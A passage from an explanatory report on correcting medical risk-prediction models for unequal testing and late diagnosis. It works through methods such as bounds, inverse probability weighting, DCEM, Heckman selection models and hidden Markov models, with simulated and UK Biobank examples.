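Tal argues that the trade-off many researchers see between accuracy and fairness often comes from measuring accuracy against the wrong thing. Suppose a developer changes the model in the two-group example so that it predicts a risk of 10% for everyone. Measured against actual disease, the observed-to-expected ratio is now exactly 1 in both groups, so the model is both fairer and more accurate. Measured against the records, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.65 in Group A and 0.28 in Group B, so the developer appears to have given up accuracy to treat the groups equally.

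Better labels remove only the conflicts that flawed labels created. For example, type 2 diabetes is more common in Black and Asian ethnic groups in England than in the rest of the population, so a rule that gave every ethnic group the same number of tests per person would conflict with even a perfectly accurate prediction of disease.

Tal also says that any fairness criteria in the definition of the target become part of the standard for accuracy. This is riskier, because almost any adjustment could then count as an improvement in accuracy. Zezulka and Genin warn, about other methods, that predictions with values built into them cannot help people who disagree about those values. One member of a health board may want to find as many cases as possible for the money, and another may want to prioritize patients whom the service has neglected. Both can use an unadjusted estimate of who is ill,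 but if the score is adjusted to suit one of them, the other can learn little from it.

Zezulka and Genin therefore want to predict what would happen under each available option, judge those predictions largely on their accuracy, and debate goals afterwards. This separation seems better for diagnosis, because removing the effects of unequal testing from an estimate of disease corrects a factual error, and a health service can debate separately how to share out the tests.

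### Three versions of the target

"The diagnosis under timely and accurate testing" can mean at least three things, and Tal's paper contains all of them. It says that doctors want to know the risk of disease regardless of diagnosis, that they want to know how likely a test is to reveal something important, and, for skin cancer, that they want to know what equally reliable diagnosis would have found. In the notation of this report:

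- **Disease status** is P(Y = 1 | X, A), the chance that a patient with features X in group A has the disease.
- **The result if tested now** is P(Ỹ = 1 | X, A, do(T = 1)), the chance of a positive result if the patient has the test.
- **Diagnosis at a reference group's testing rate** is P(D^(Ã = 0) = 1 | X, A), the chance of a diagnosis by some date if the health service tested the patient as it tests the reference group.

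Here, do(T = 1) means that everyone with the same features has the test, including those whom doctors would not have tested and those who would have refused. Patients with T = 1 are only those whom doctors chose to test. In the earlier example where doctors noticed signs missing from the record, 40% of the patients they tested were ill, but the rate under do(T = 1) is 10%.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, show when the result if tested equals disease status:

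P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Ỹ = 1 | X, T = 1) = P(Ỹ = 1 | X, do(T = 1)).

Their equation leaves out A because they assume that a patient's group has no effect on disease beyond what the features capture. The equation also requires a perfectly sensitive test, no false positives, and no unrecorded reasons for testing that are related to disease. Redefining T = 1 to require a correct result, as before, makes the equation hold for imperfect tests too, but a clinic then can't carry out do(T = 1) with the test it has.

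Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose the reference-group version and estimate it with a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved disease stages. Ã is the group whose testing rate the health service applies to the patient, and 0 is the best-monitored group. In their study of kidney disease, the reference group is people with diabetes, whom doctors monitor closely. The researchers make the chance of a test at each stage of disease equal across groups, but keep real differences in risk between them.

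Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues admit that this intervention is "not necessarily well-defined". We can fairly easily imagine a practice inviting other patients for urine tests as often as it invites diabetics, but it is harder to say what would change if a doctor treated a woman as a man only when ordering one test. The target also depends on how well the health service diagnoses its best-monitored group. If that group's diagnoses are often late or missing, the prediction will be too low for everyone.

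How much the choice matters can be seen in the two-group example, where each group has 1,000 ill people and there are no false positives:

| | Share of Group B's ill people with a diagnosis | Cases in Group B | Cases in Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current records | 50% × 70% × 80% | 280 | 648 |
| Group A's referral rate | 80% × 70% × 80% | 448 | 648 |
| Group A's acceptance rate as well | 80% × 90% × 80% | 576 | 648 |
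| Group A's test sensitivity as well | 80% × 90% × 90% | 648 | 648 |
| Everyone has the current test, do(T = 1) | 100% × 100% × 80% | 800 | 900 |
| Everyone has a perfect test (disease status) | 100% × 100% × 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A developer who wants to correct doctors' decisions but leave patients' refusals in place would choose 448 as the target. The hidden Markov model has a single testing probability that does not separate offers of testing from acceptance, so its target is closer to 576. With a target of 648, the groups are equal, but the predictions still leave out 352 ill people in each group. Testing everyone with the current test finds many more cases but brings back a gap between the groups, because the test works less well in Group B.

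The size of each step in the table depends on the order of the changes, so the steps do not measure how much each cause contributes. Raising sensitivity last adds 72 cases, but raising it first would have added only 35, because fewer ill people in Group B would have been tested.

For a doctor with one test available, predicting the result if the patient were tested now is the most direct way to anticipate what the test will find. Predicting disease status is a better guide to whether the patient needs a more sensitive test, or should be re-examined after a negative result. The reference-group version suits a health service that wants to know what would change if it treated one group as well as it already treats another.

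### What a specification must fix

Two developers could both promise to predict diabetes under timely and accurate testing and produce very different risks. To make the target usable, they have to settle five things:

- **The test.** Ultrasound misses some womb cancers, so "would have a positive scan" and "has cancer" are different targets. Kernahan and colleagues also ask whether doctors or pathology results should supply the labels, and whether the doctors should be specialists or general practitioners.
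- **The threshold.** At the Toronto children's hospital described earlier, the share of admissions with high potassium depended on which laboratory limit the researchers applied. A lower threshold finds more disease, including mild disease that might never harm the patient (overdiagnosis).
- **The time limit.** Suppose doctors test a random 30% of one group and 10% of another each year. After one year the first group is three times as likely to have had a test. After five years the shares are 83% and 41%, so the gap has narrowed to about double.
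- **The population.** The target may cover everyone registered with a practice or only people with symptoms. Adebamowo and colleagues recommend asking whether the measure tracks the intended condition in every population where the model will be used.
- **What is held equal.** The developer has to say whether referral, acceptance and sensitivity should match those of a reference group, or whether everyone has the test.

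For type 2 diabetes, a specification might read: "the chance that an HbA1c test within 30 days would show 48 millimoles per mole or more, if every adult aged 40 or over at this practice without diagnosed diabetes had one". This is the do(T = 1) version, which assumes that even people who would refuse the test have it. The predicted result includes any error in the test. The practice could check the predictions by testing a random sample of those adults. Tal would also have the developer report accuracy against this target with a margin of uncertainty. That margin would have to account for anyone in the sample who declined the test.

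## Estimating the results untested patients would have had

Most developers cannot test a random sample of patients. They have only past records, and doctors and patients chose who was tested. Developers must therefore estimate what the untested patients' results would have been, and every method depends on an assumption about how those patients differ from the tested ones.

### What the records allow on their own

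Suppose doctors tested 30% of patients and 20% of the tests were positive. If the test is perfect, 6% of all patients are certainly ill (30% × 20%). The untested 70% could all be healthy or all be ill, so the true prevalence could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. In symbols,

P(Ỹ = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Ỹ = 1) + P(T = 0).

These bounds come from *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988), which applied them to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Six months after the first interviews, researchers could find only 64 of 106 men, 21 of whom now had a home. Between 20% and 59% of the 106 men therefore had a home, depending on how many of the other 42 did.

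The distance between the bounds equals the untested share, so collecting more records of the same kind does not narrow it. It is widest for the groups tested least. In the earlier example of a feedback loop, two groups each had a true risk of 10%, and doctors tested 80% of Group A and 50% of Group B. If a tenth of the tests were positive in each group, the prevalence could be 8% to 28% in Group A and 5% to 55% in Group B. It is impossible to tell from these records alone which group has more disease.

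Doctors usually test the patients they consider most at risk. If untested patients are no more likely to be ill than tested ones, the top of the interval in the first example falls from 76% to 20%. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, call this assumption testing monotonicity. Early in the pandemic, when Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population and Italy 1.2%, they used it to put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois and between 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy.

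These intervals are wide because Manski and Molinari assumed that 10% to 40% of negative results were wrong. In the first example, that assumption would raise the bottom of the interval from 6% to 8.4% and the top from 20% to 52%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) narrows such intervals by also assuming a minimum for how well doctors target their tests. If the test in the first example is perfect and the odds of disease are at least twice as high among tested patients as among untested ones, the top falls from 20% to about 14%.

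The assumption of testing monotonicity can be wrong. Among the Washington emergency patients described earlier, those who declined an HIV test were more likely to have the virus than those who accepted one. An interval for a whole group also doesn't help much in choosing which members to test. Estimating each patient's risk requires stronger assumptions.

### If the record contains every reason for testing

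The most common assumption is that testing is unrelated to disease among patients with the same recorded features. If this holds, tested and untested patients with the same features have the same risk, and a developer can train a model on tested patients alone.

Such a model fits best for the kinds of patient whom doctors test most. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by counting each tested patient 1 ÷ P(T = 1 | X, A) times, so that a patient with a 10% chance of being tested stands for ten people. In an invented example, doctors test most patients who have symptoms and few who do not:

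| | With symptoms | Without symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 200 | 20 |
| Tested | 800 | 100 |
| Positive results | 160 | 2 |
| Weight of each tested patient | 1.25 | 10 |
| Positive results after weighting | 200 | 20 |

Of the 900 tests, 18% are positive. After weighting, the estimated prevalence is 220 in 2,000, or 11%, which is correct.

Weighting becomes unreliable when doctors almost never test some kinds of patient. If they test only two of the 1,000 patients without symptoms, each of the two stands for 500 people. Usually both results are negative, and the developer estimates that none of the 1,000 is ill. About 4% of the time one is positive, and the estimate jumps to 500. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent such jumps, but a cap brings back some of the bias. If doctors test nobody without symptoms, weighting can't estimate how many of those patients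 are ill.

An unweighted model trained on tested patients has the same gap in its data, but the gap is harder to notice because the model still calculates a risk for patients without symptoms. It does so by extending whatever pattern it found among patients with symptoms. Chang and Wiens expect such gaps to be common in medicine, because doctors often follow rules that call for a test only if the patient has certain symptoms.

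### Filling in the missing results

Chang and Wiens' own algorithm learns from the untested patients as well. It is called Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). Expectation-maximisation is a general method for data with a missing variable, here the true disease status Y. It alternates between filling in the missing values and refitting the model. DCEM works as follows:

1. Train a model on tested patients only, and use it to calculate a provisional risk for everyone.
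2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's testing probability, t̂ ("t hat"), from the patient's features and group. This model stays fixed from then on.
3. Give each patient a provisional label, Q. For a tested patient, Q is the test result (0 or 1). For an untested patient, Q is the current predicted risk, for example 0.40.
4. Retrain the first model on all patients. Its predictions, ŷ ("y hat"), should make the sum of L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(Ỹ, ŷ × t̂) over all patients as small as possible.
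5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions stop improving.

L is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions far from their labels: L(a, b) = −a log b − (1 − a) log(1 − b). The first term in step 4 keeps each prediction close to the provisional label. The second compares the recorded label with ŷ × t̂, the chance of a recorded diagnosis under the product formula of Chang, Sjoding and Wiens.

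For an untested patient the recorded label is 0, so the quantity to minimise is

−Q log ŷ − (1 − Q) log(1 − ŷ) − Q log(1 − ŷt̂).

Setting its derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation:

t̂(1 + Q)ŷ² − (1 + 2Qt̂)ŷ + Q = 0.

If the provisional risk is 0.40 and the testing probability is 0.5, the equation becomes 0.7ŷ² − 1.4ŷ + 0.4 = 0. Its only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.35. Other testing probabilities give different results:

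| Testing probability | Prediction that minimises the penalty |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |

The last term penalises a high predicted risk for a patient with no recorded diagnosis, more heavily if doctors usually test similar patients. The algorithm therefore lowers the predicted risk of untested patients more in well-tested groups than in undertested ones. Chang and Wiens intend this to offset the original bias, which makes undertested groups look healthier than they are. The final model uses only the features, so the table shows the direction in which each patient shifts the model's predictions, not the patient's final prediction.

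DCEM assumes that testing is unrelated to disease among patients with the same features, so if an untested patient's provisional risk of 0.40 is correct, the best estimate remains 0.40. The reduction is therefore not evidence about the patient's health. The last term would be zero if the formula used the actual decision not to test (0) in place of the testing probability. Chang and Wiens point this out, but use the probability because they want the term to counteract unequal testing.

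DCEM's predictions are also better for ranking patients than for estimating their risk. For a tested patient with a positive result, a high prediction reduces the penalty through both terms in step 4, so positive results count twice. Suppose doctors test everyone with certain features and 40% are ill. The prediction that minimises the penalty is then (2 × 40) ÷ (2 × 40 + 60), or 57%. Chang and Wiens note that double counting does not affect ranking, which is what they evaluate. A clinic that wanted to tell patients their risk would have to recalibrate the predictions first.

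### How well DCEM ranks patients

Chang and Wiens simulated 20,000 patients each for training, tuning and evaluating the models. In their main setting, a quarter of patients were ill and doctors tested a quarter. One group was half as likely to be ill as the other but twice as likely to be tested. They repeated the simulation with 12 different boundaries between ill and healthy patients.

They measured the difference in model performance between groups with the ROC gap, which is the area between the two groups' ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the share of ill patients a model correctly flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, as the cut-off changes. The gap is zero if the model works equally well in both groups. The table gives the median gap over the 12 boundaries, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

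| | AUC | ROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients only | 0.808 (0.623–0.876) | 0.052 (0.020–0.093) |
| Tested patients, weighted | 0.829 (0.598–0.874) | 0.048 (0.020–0.104) |
| DCEM | 0.791 (0.763–0.820) | 0.031 (0.019–0.072) |

A model that counted untested patients as healthy had a median AUC of only 0.657 in the same setting. Weighting had the best median, but for some boundaries it ranked patients little better than guessing. DCEM had a lower median but avoided those failures, which makes it a reasonable choice for a developer who cannot know which boundary applies.

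Both parts of the algorithm contributed. Without the second term in step 4, the median AUC fell to 0.767 and the ROC gap rose to 0.056. When the missing results were also filled in only once, the AUC was 0.676.

Across the 224 simulated settings, DCEM did best when doctors undertested the sicker group and ran at least half as many tests as there were ill patients. With fewer than a third as many tests as ill patients, it did worse than other methods. When tests were plentiful, training on tested patients was good enough. DCEM also lost its advantage in the ROC gap when the sicker group received more of the tests, because the recorded labels then already rank patients in roughly the right order.

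Chang and Wiens also used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston hospital database, to predict which of 5,301 patients would develop sepsis in the eight hours after a three-hour observation period. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so they treated the recorded outcomes as the truth. They then hid some of these outcomes using invented testing rules based on breathing rate, blood pressure and race.

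In the setting they highlight, DCEM had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on all the true labels. DCEM therefore did almost as well as the model with all the labels, though even that model was not very accurate. DCEM's median ROC gap of 0.105 was larger than that of three other methods. One of those three was trained on a single racial group and had an AUC of 0.342, which is worse than guessing.

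In both experiments the researchers wrote the testing rules, and the rules used only recorded information. The experiments therefore measure how well DCEM works when its main assumption is true.

### Learning from positive cases alone

Positive-unlabelled learning does not use negative test results. It treats recorded cases as ill and everyone else as a mixture of ill and healthy people. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the example of a study that compares diagnosed patients with supposedly healthy controls, some of whom have the disease without knowing it.

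The standard assumption is that recorded cases have the same features, on average, as unrecorded ones. Every ill patient then has the same chance, c, of a recorded diagnosis, and

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Ỹ = 1 | X) ÷ c.

If c is 50%, the developer doubles every prediction. Doubling does not change the order of patients, so it cannot correct a ranking that undertesting has distorted. The assumption is also implausible for most diagnoses, because doctors look harder for disease in some patients than in others.

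Some newer methods let the chance of a recorded diagnosis depend on the patient's features. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues) adjusts existing methods to account for biased labelling. This raised one method's accuracy from 85.2% to 92.3% on images of handwritten digits, and another's from 82.5% to 83.3% on photographs of objects. These tests used images rather than medical records, where nobody knows how the labelling is biased.

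In Chang and Wiens's main simulation, a method of this kind had a lower AUC than DCEM. They attribute this to the method discarding negative test results. In the example at the start of this section, 24% of all patients tested negative, and positive-unlabelled learning would treat them as untested.

### If doctors know things the record lacks

None of these methods works if doctors act on signs they do not write down. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, doctors who noticed unrecorded signs found 8 of the 10 ill patients with 20 tests. A model trained on the tested patients predicts a risk of 40%, but the true risk is 10% overall and 2.5% among the untested. Weighting does not correct this, because patients with identical records have identical weights. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) found with electrocardiograms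 that the ranking can reverse among untested patients.

The economist James Heckman developed a model for this problem in the 1970s, and the selection models for HIV surveys are versions of it. The original has one equation for testing and another for a numerical result, such as an HbA1c reading:

T = 1 if X·b + u > 0, and otherwise T = 0

R = X·β + Z

R is the result, X·b and X·β are weighted sums of the patient's features, and u and Z are unrecorded influences on testing and on the result, respectively. The model assumes that u and Z follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If doctors order tests in response to unrecorded signs of high blood sugar, ρ is positive.

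The average result among tested patients with features X is then

E(R | X, T = 1) = X·β + ρσλ,

where σ is the standard deviation of Z, and λ (the inverse Mills ratio) depends only on the testing probability. At a testing probability of 90%, λ is about 0.2, and at 10% it is about 1.8. If ρσ is 4 millimoles per mole, tested patients who had a 90% chance of a test average 0.8 above what their features predict, while those who had a 10% chance average 7 above. A doctor who tests an apparently low-risk patient has probably seen something worrying.

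The usual way to fit the model has two steps:

1. Estimate the testing probability from everyone's records, and calculate λ for each tested patient.
2. Fit the results of tested patients using the features and λ together. The weight on λ is an estimate of ρσ. To predict the result for a patient drawn from the whole population, leave λ out.

λ is hard to separate from the features because both come from the same record. An instrument, such as a persuasive interviewer, can separate them because it changes the probability of testing without affecting the result. Without an instrument, the separation depends entirely on the assumed bell curve.

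In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) simulated the difference an instrument makes. With ρ at 0.9, Howe measured how often a model's 90% prediction intervals contained the true value in the region where cases were least likely to enter the data. For ordinary models, the rate was 64%. Weighting by the exact selection probabilities lowered it to 43%, because it gave the most weight to the few cases that had entered the data despite being unlikely to. The two-step Heckman method reached 89% with an instrument and 40% without one.

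Howe's simulated data followed the bell curve exactly, so the 89% is close to a best case. The result also depends on a valid instrument, which few medical records contain. Some hospitals may have one because they effectively assign patients to doctors at random and the doctors differ in how readily they order tests. Without an instrument, a developer needs another source of information.

### Adding a known prevalence

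Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, replace the instrument with two facts that a developer might know about a disease. Their model has three equations:

r = X·β + Z

P(Y = 1) = s(r)

P(T = 1) = s(αr + X·Δ)

The risk score r combines the recorded features with Z, which stands for unrecorded factors that affect the risk and that the doctor may notice. The function s converts a score into a probability. α sets how steeply testing rises with risk. Δ has one value for each feature, which describes how that feature changes the chance of a test among patients at the same risk. A negative value means doctors undertest patients with more of that feature.

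Balachandar and colleagues prove that the Heckman model is a special case of a more general version of these equations. They then add two constraints:

- **Prevalence.** The average risk over all patients must match a published figure. In the first example, a known prevalence of 10% would mean that the untested patients have a prevalence of 5.7%, because the tested ones account for 6 of the 10 percentage points.
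- **Expertise.** At least one feature affects testing only through risk, so its Δ is zero. The researchers suggest height for breast cancer. Taller women may have more tests because they are at higher risk, but a doctor would not treat a tall and a short woman at equal risk differently.

The expertise constraint is nearly the opposite of an instrument. An instrument affects testing but is unrelated to disease, while height affects testing only because it is related to disease. If height raises the risk score by some amount and the testing score by twice that amount, α must be 2.

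For the Heckman version, the researchers prove that fixing one unknown cannot, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise. The proof assumes that the fixed value is correct. In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint made nearly all the estimates more precise and more accurate.

### Breast cancer in the UK Biobank

Balachandar and colleagues applied the model to 54,746 women in the UK Biobank, a large research database of volunteers. The women were all 45 or under at the start of a ten-year period. The features were genetic risk, previous breast biopsy, age at first period, height, neighbourhood deprivation, race and age. T indicated whether a woman had a mammogram (a breast X-ray) in the ten years, and Y indicated whether she was diagnosed with breast cancer.

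About 51% of the women had a mammogram, and about 3% of those were diagnosed. Manski's bounds would put the prevalence between 1.5% and 50.5%. The researchers set it at 2%, based on published cancer statistics, which implies that about 1% of the untested women had or would develop cancer.

They checked the fitted model in four ways:

- **Diagnoses.** Among tested women held back from training, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk were diagnosed, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth. Among untested women who later returned for a follow-up visit, the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. The AUC was 0.63 in both groups, about the same as for established breast cancer models with similar features.
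- **Unrecorded influences.** The researchers withheld family history from the model. Of the fifth of women with the highest estimated Z, 15.6% had a mother or sister with breast cancer, compared with 7.5% of the lowest fifth.
- **Known causes.** Genetic risk had the strongest link with cancer. Previous biopsy, older age and an earlier first period also raised the estimated risk, as other research would predict.
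- **Known policy.** The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years. The model correctly estimated that women aged 40 to 45 at the start, all of whom would be 50 or older by the end of the ten years, had more tests than younger women at the same risk.

The follow-up diagnoses are the most relevant check, because they concern women who had no test in the study period. But they cover only women who came back, and a diagnosis still required a later test. The family history check is weaker than it looks, because the model estimates a high Z for women who had a test or a diagnosis that their recorded features did not predict, and a family history of cancer makes both testing and diagnosis more likely.

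The method was also only modestly better than a much simpler one. Among the untested women who returned, its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.60 for a model that treated all untested women as healthy. In both models, women in the highest fifth of predicted risk were 2.5 times as likely to be diagnosed at follow-up as women in the lowest fifth.

The researchers found that women at high genetic risk had fewer mammograms than their overall risk warranted, which is plausible because their doctors may not have had the genetic information. The model also estimated that Black and Asian women had too few tests, but the data included few of them and the intervals included zero. For yes-or-no diagnoses, the records are not enough to determine both α and the spread of Z, so the researchers fixed α at 1. When they tried 2, undertesting by genetic risk appeared larger, so its direction is better supported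 than its size.

Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, contrary to what is known about breast cancer. Young women rarely have mammograms, and those who do often have a reason for concern, so those tested were unusually likely to have cancer. Training on tested women only and inverse probability weighting produced the same false pattern. With the constraint, the model could not assign such high risks to the many untested young women, and the false pattern disappeared.

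Assuming 50% more or less cancer among untested women left the estimates similar, so the result does not depend on knowing the prevalence exactly. But the women may differ from the population used to calculate the published prevalence. According to the paper's appendix, the ten years came before each woman's first visit to the Biobank, so nobody who died of breast cancer in that time could take part.

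Published figures can also leave out undiagnosed cases, which is the problem the method is meant to correct. Cancer statistics, for example, count only diagnosed cancers. Surveys that test everyone who agrees, like those for diabetes in England, are a better source. A single national figure is also little help in comparing groups, because the missed cases could be divided between them in many ways without changing the total.

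### Choosing an assumption

Each method fails in different circumstances:

| | What it assumes | How that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing monotonicity | Untested patients are no likelier to be ill than tested ones | Ill people avoid the test |
| Tested patients only, with or without weighting | The record contains every reason for testing that is related to disease, and doctors test some patients of every kind | A doctor orders a test because a patient looks pale, and does not record it |
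| DCEM | The same, and a patient's group has no effect on disease beyond the recorded features | The same symptom indicates different risks in women and men |
| Standard positive-unlabelled learning | Recorded cases resemble unrecorded ones | Doctors mostly find severe cases |
| Heckman model | There is a valid instrument, or the unrecorded influences follow a bell curve | Doctors who test more also see sicker patients |
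| Balachandar and colleagues | The prevalence is right, and some features affect testing only through risk | A previous biopsy leads to routine mammograms whatever the patient's risk |

All of these methods also treat testing as either done or not done, so they cannot correct for late diagnoses.

A developer cannot choose between the assumptions by seeing which method fits the records best. In the example of 100 patients with identical records, doctors test 20 and find 8 cases. If they choose whom to test at random, about 40 of the 100 are ill. If they choose based on signs they don't record, the number could be 10. The records are the same in both cases, so collecting more of the same kind would not show which assumption is correct.

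Some recent work therefore avoids relying on a single estimate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) returns to bounds when decision makers see more than the record contains, and gives exact estimates only under the assumption that they do not. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) adds a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers vary the strength of the unrecorded influences and check how much the estimate changes. If a group still appears undertested when those influences are as strong as doctors think plausible, the finding deserves more trust than a single corrected figure.

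Hospitals differ in their patients as well as in their testing. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines both differences together in intensive care, where the outcome is known only if a clinician ordered the relevant test within 12 or 24 hours. Correcting for only one difference could give a misleading estimate of how a model would perform at a new hospital.

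## Correcting for late diagnosis

If a patient develops kidney disease in the second year of a five-year study and doctors find it in the seventh year, the patient's label is 0 because the diagnosis, though accurate, came after the study ended. Such delays can be longer in some groups than in others.

When a disease steadily worsens, patients who wait longer for a test tend to be sicker when tested, so the severity recorded at testing is a clue to delay. *Understanding Ethnic Inequalities in Cancer Diagnosis in UK Primary Care* (Down, Barlow and colleagues, 2026) reports that Black patients in England are more likely than White patients to have late-stage disease when diagnosed with cancer of the breast, ovary, womb or colon. The time from first reported symptoms to diagnosis is also longer for Black and Asian patients in the UK.

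### Stage at diagnosis as evidence of delay

Suppose a disease has an early and a late stage. Let b be the chance that doctors test an early-stage patient in a given period, and q the chance that an untested early-stage patient progresses to the late stage before the next one. In each period the early stage can end in a diagnosis, with probability b, or in progression, with probability (1 − b) × q. The share of cases that doctors catch early is therefore

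b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × q).

If early-stage disease has a 10% chance of becoming late-stage each period (q = 10%), doctors who test 10% of early-stage patients per period catch 53% of cases early, and doctors who test 5% catch 34%. But doctors who test 10% also catch only 34% early if q is about 21%. A high share of late-stage diagnoses can therefore result from either slow testing or fast progression.

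HIV researchers use outside information to separate changes in new infections from changes in how quickly infections are diagnosed. In *HIV incidence in men who have sex with men*, Birrell, Gill and colleagues (2013) used the CD4 count at diagnosis, a measure of immune cells that decline as untreated infection advances. They based the rate of decline on people whose infection dates were well known. Birrell and colleagues found no significant change in new infections among men who have sex with men in England and Wales between 2001 and 2010, although annual diagnoses rose from 1,640 to 2,550. They estimated that the average time from infection to diagnosis had fallen from 4.0 to 3.2 years, so more of the existing infections were being diagnosed.

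An Amsterdam study, *Estimating the potential to prevent locally acquired HIV infections*, used data from 19,788 people with observed infection dates. Few other diseases have data like this, because the start of a silent disease usually goes unnoticed.

### A hidden Markov model

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use stage at diagnosis to correct a prediction model without any outside figures. Their method relies on a hidden Markov model, which describes something that changes over time and that nobody observes directly. "Markov" means that the next stage depends on the current stage but not on earlier ones. In each period, a patient has no disease, early disease or late disease, and moves between these stages with the following probabilities:

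| Stage now | No disease next | Early next | Late next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1 − h | h | 0 |
| Early | 0 | 1 − q | q |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The chance of falling ill, h, depends on the patient's features and group, and can change over time. The chance of progressing, q, is the same for everyone. The zeros mean that nobody recovers or skips the early stage.

The records contain only signals of the hidden stage: a negative test, an early-stage diagnosis, a late-stage diagnosis, or no test. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assume that tests are always correct, and that how often doctors test depends on the patient's stage and group. In their main simulation, the chances of a test in each period were:

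| | Reference group | Underdiagnosed group |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | 2.5% | 1% |
| Early disease | 10% | 5% |
| Late disease | 30% | 30% |

They set the same rate for late disease in both groups because its symptoms should prompt a test for anyone.

A period without a test still carries information. Suppose a patient in the underdiagnosed group has a 90% chance of no disease, 8% of early disease and 2% of late disease, and goes untested this period. Doctors would have had a 30% chance of finding late disease, so the lack of a test is slight evidence against it, and the probabilities become 90.8%, 7.7% and 1.4%. If h is 1% and q is 10%, the probabilities at the start of the next period are 89.9%, 7.9% and 2.2%. A negative test would instead have put the chance of no disease at 100%.

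To fit the model, a program considers every path the hidden disease could have taken. Over ten periods there are 57, such as four periods healthy, three early and three late. The probability of a patient's record is

P(record) = sum over all paths of P(path) × P(record | path).

The program looks for the values of h, q and the testing rates that make the records of all patients together most probable.

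### Relabelling undiagnosed patients

The target is the chance that a patient would have been diagnosed by the end of follow-up if doctors had tested them at the reference group's rate. To calculate it, the researchers keep the fitted disease process and replace only the testing rates. With the rates above and a q of 10%, a patient who has early disease from the first of ten periods has a 68% chance of a diagnosis by the end at the underdiagnosed group's testing rates, and 80% at the reference group's. For a patient who falls ill in the eighth period, the chances are 20% and 31%. The gap is proportionally larger for recent cases because doctors have had less time to diagnose them.

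The researchers then change as few labels as possible, so that mistakes in the hidden Markov model don't spread through the whole dataset:

1. Everyone in the reference group keeps their label.
2. Everyone with a diagnosis keeps it, on the assumption that more frequent testing would not have prevented it.
3. Each undiagnosed patient in the other group receives a new label, drawn at random. The chance of a 1 is the patient's estimated chance of a diagnosis at the reference rate, after scaling.
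4. An ordinary prediction model learns from the new labels.

The scaling prevents double counting. Suppose the underdiagnosed group has 1,000 patients, of whom 30 have a diagnosis, and the hidden Markov model estimates that 40 would have one at the reference rate. Those 40 are a sum of probabilities over all 1,000 patients. The 30 diagnosed patients might contribute only 21, because the calculation replays the testing, and some of them owe their diagnosis to a lucky test that might not happen again. The other 970 contribute 19. But step 2 counts all 30 diagnoses in full, so drawing 19 more would give 49 cases. The researchers therefore shrink the probabilities of undiagnosed patients by the factor

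(expected diagnoses − recorded diagnoses) ÷ (sum of probabilities among the undiagnosed) = (40 − 30) ÷ 19 = 0.53.

An undiagnosed patient with a 6% chance of a diagnosis at the reference rate now has about a 3% chance of being assigned a 1, and the group's expected total is 40.

### Four simulated scenarios

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated 50,000 patients over ten periods, with a fifth of them in the underdiagnosed group, and repeated the simulation 200 times. They evaluated each model on 50,000 new patients whom simulated doctors had tested at the reference rate regardless of group. The table gives the average observed-to-expected ratio in the underdiagnosed group.

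| | Uncorrected | Group left out of the inputs | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late disease | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in the underdiagnosed group | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Some patients have undiagnosed disease at the start | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.01 |

When all the assumptions held, the correction removed nearly all the underestimation. It did not improve the ranking of patients within the underdiagnosed group, where every model had an AUC of 0.70.

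Missed cases distorted the fitted model's estimates the most. It estimated a 65% chance of progression per period, when the true figure was 10%, and a 44% chance of testing an early-stage patient in the reference group, when the true figure was also 10%. A model that treats every negative result as proof of health has to assume that the disease began after the last negative test. If that test was wrong, the disease appears to have developed and been diagnosed very quickly, so the model infers few undiagnosed cases. The simulated test was equally sensitive in both groups, so the scenario does not cover tests that are less sensitive in one of them.

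When the disease progressed a little faster in the underdiagnosed group, the correction turned an underestimate of risk into an overestimate. The true chance of progression per period was 10% in the reference group and 13% in the underdiagnosed group, but the model used a single rate for both, which it estimated at 11.2%. It therefore counted some of the extra late-stage diagnoses as the result of slow testing and added too many cases.

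The starting cases show that a model can predict well without a correct account of the disease. The model's account of how new cases build up over time was badly wrong, but its predictions were almost perfectly calibrated.

### Kidney disease in the UK Biobank

Chronic kidney disease suits the method because its early stages cause no symptoms. The researchers followed 123,460 UK Biobank participants for five years, in six-month periods, using their general practice and hospital records. Doctors diagnosed the disease in 3,524 of them. The researchers estimated the stage for the few diagnoses that had none recorded, which gave 735 early diagnoses (stages 1 and 2) and 2,789 late ones (stages 3 to 5).

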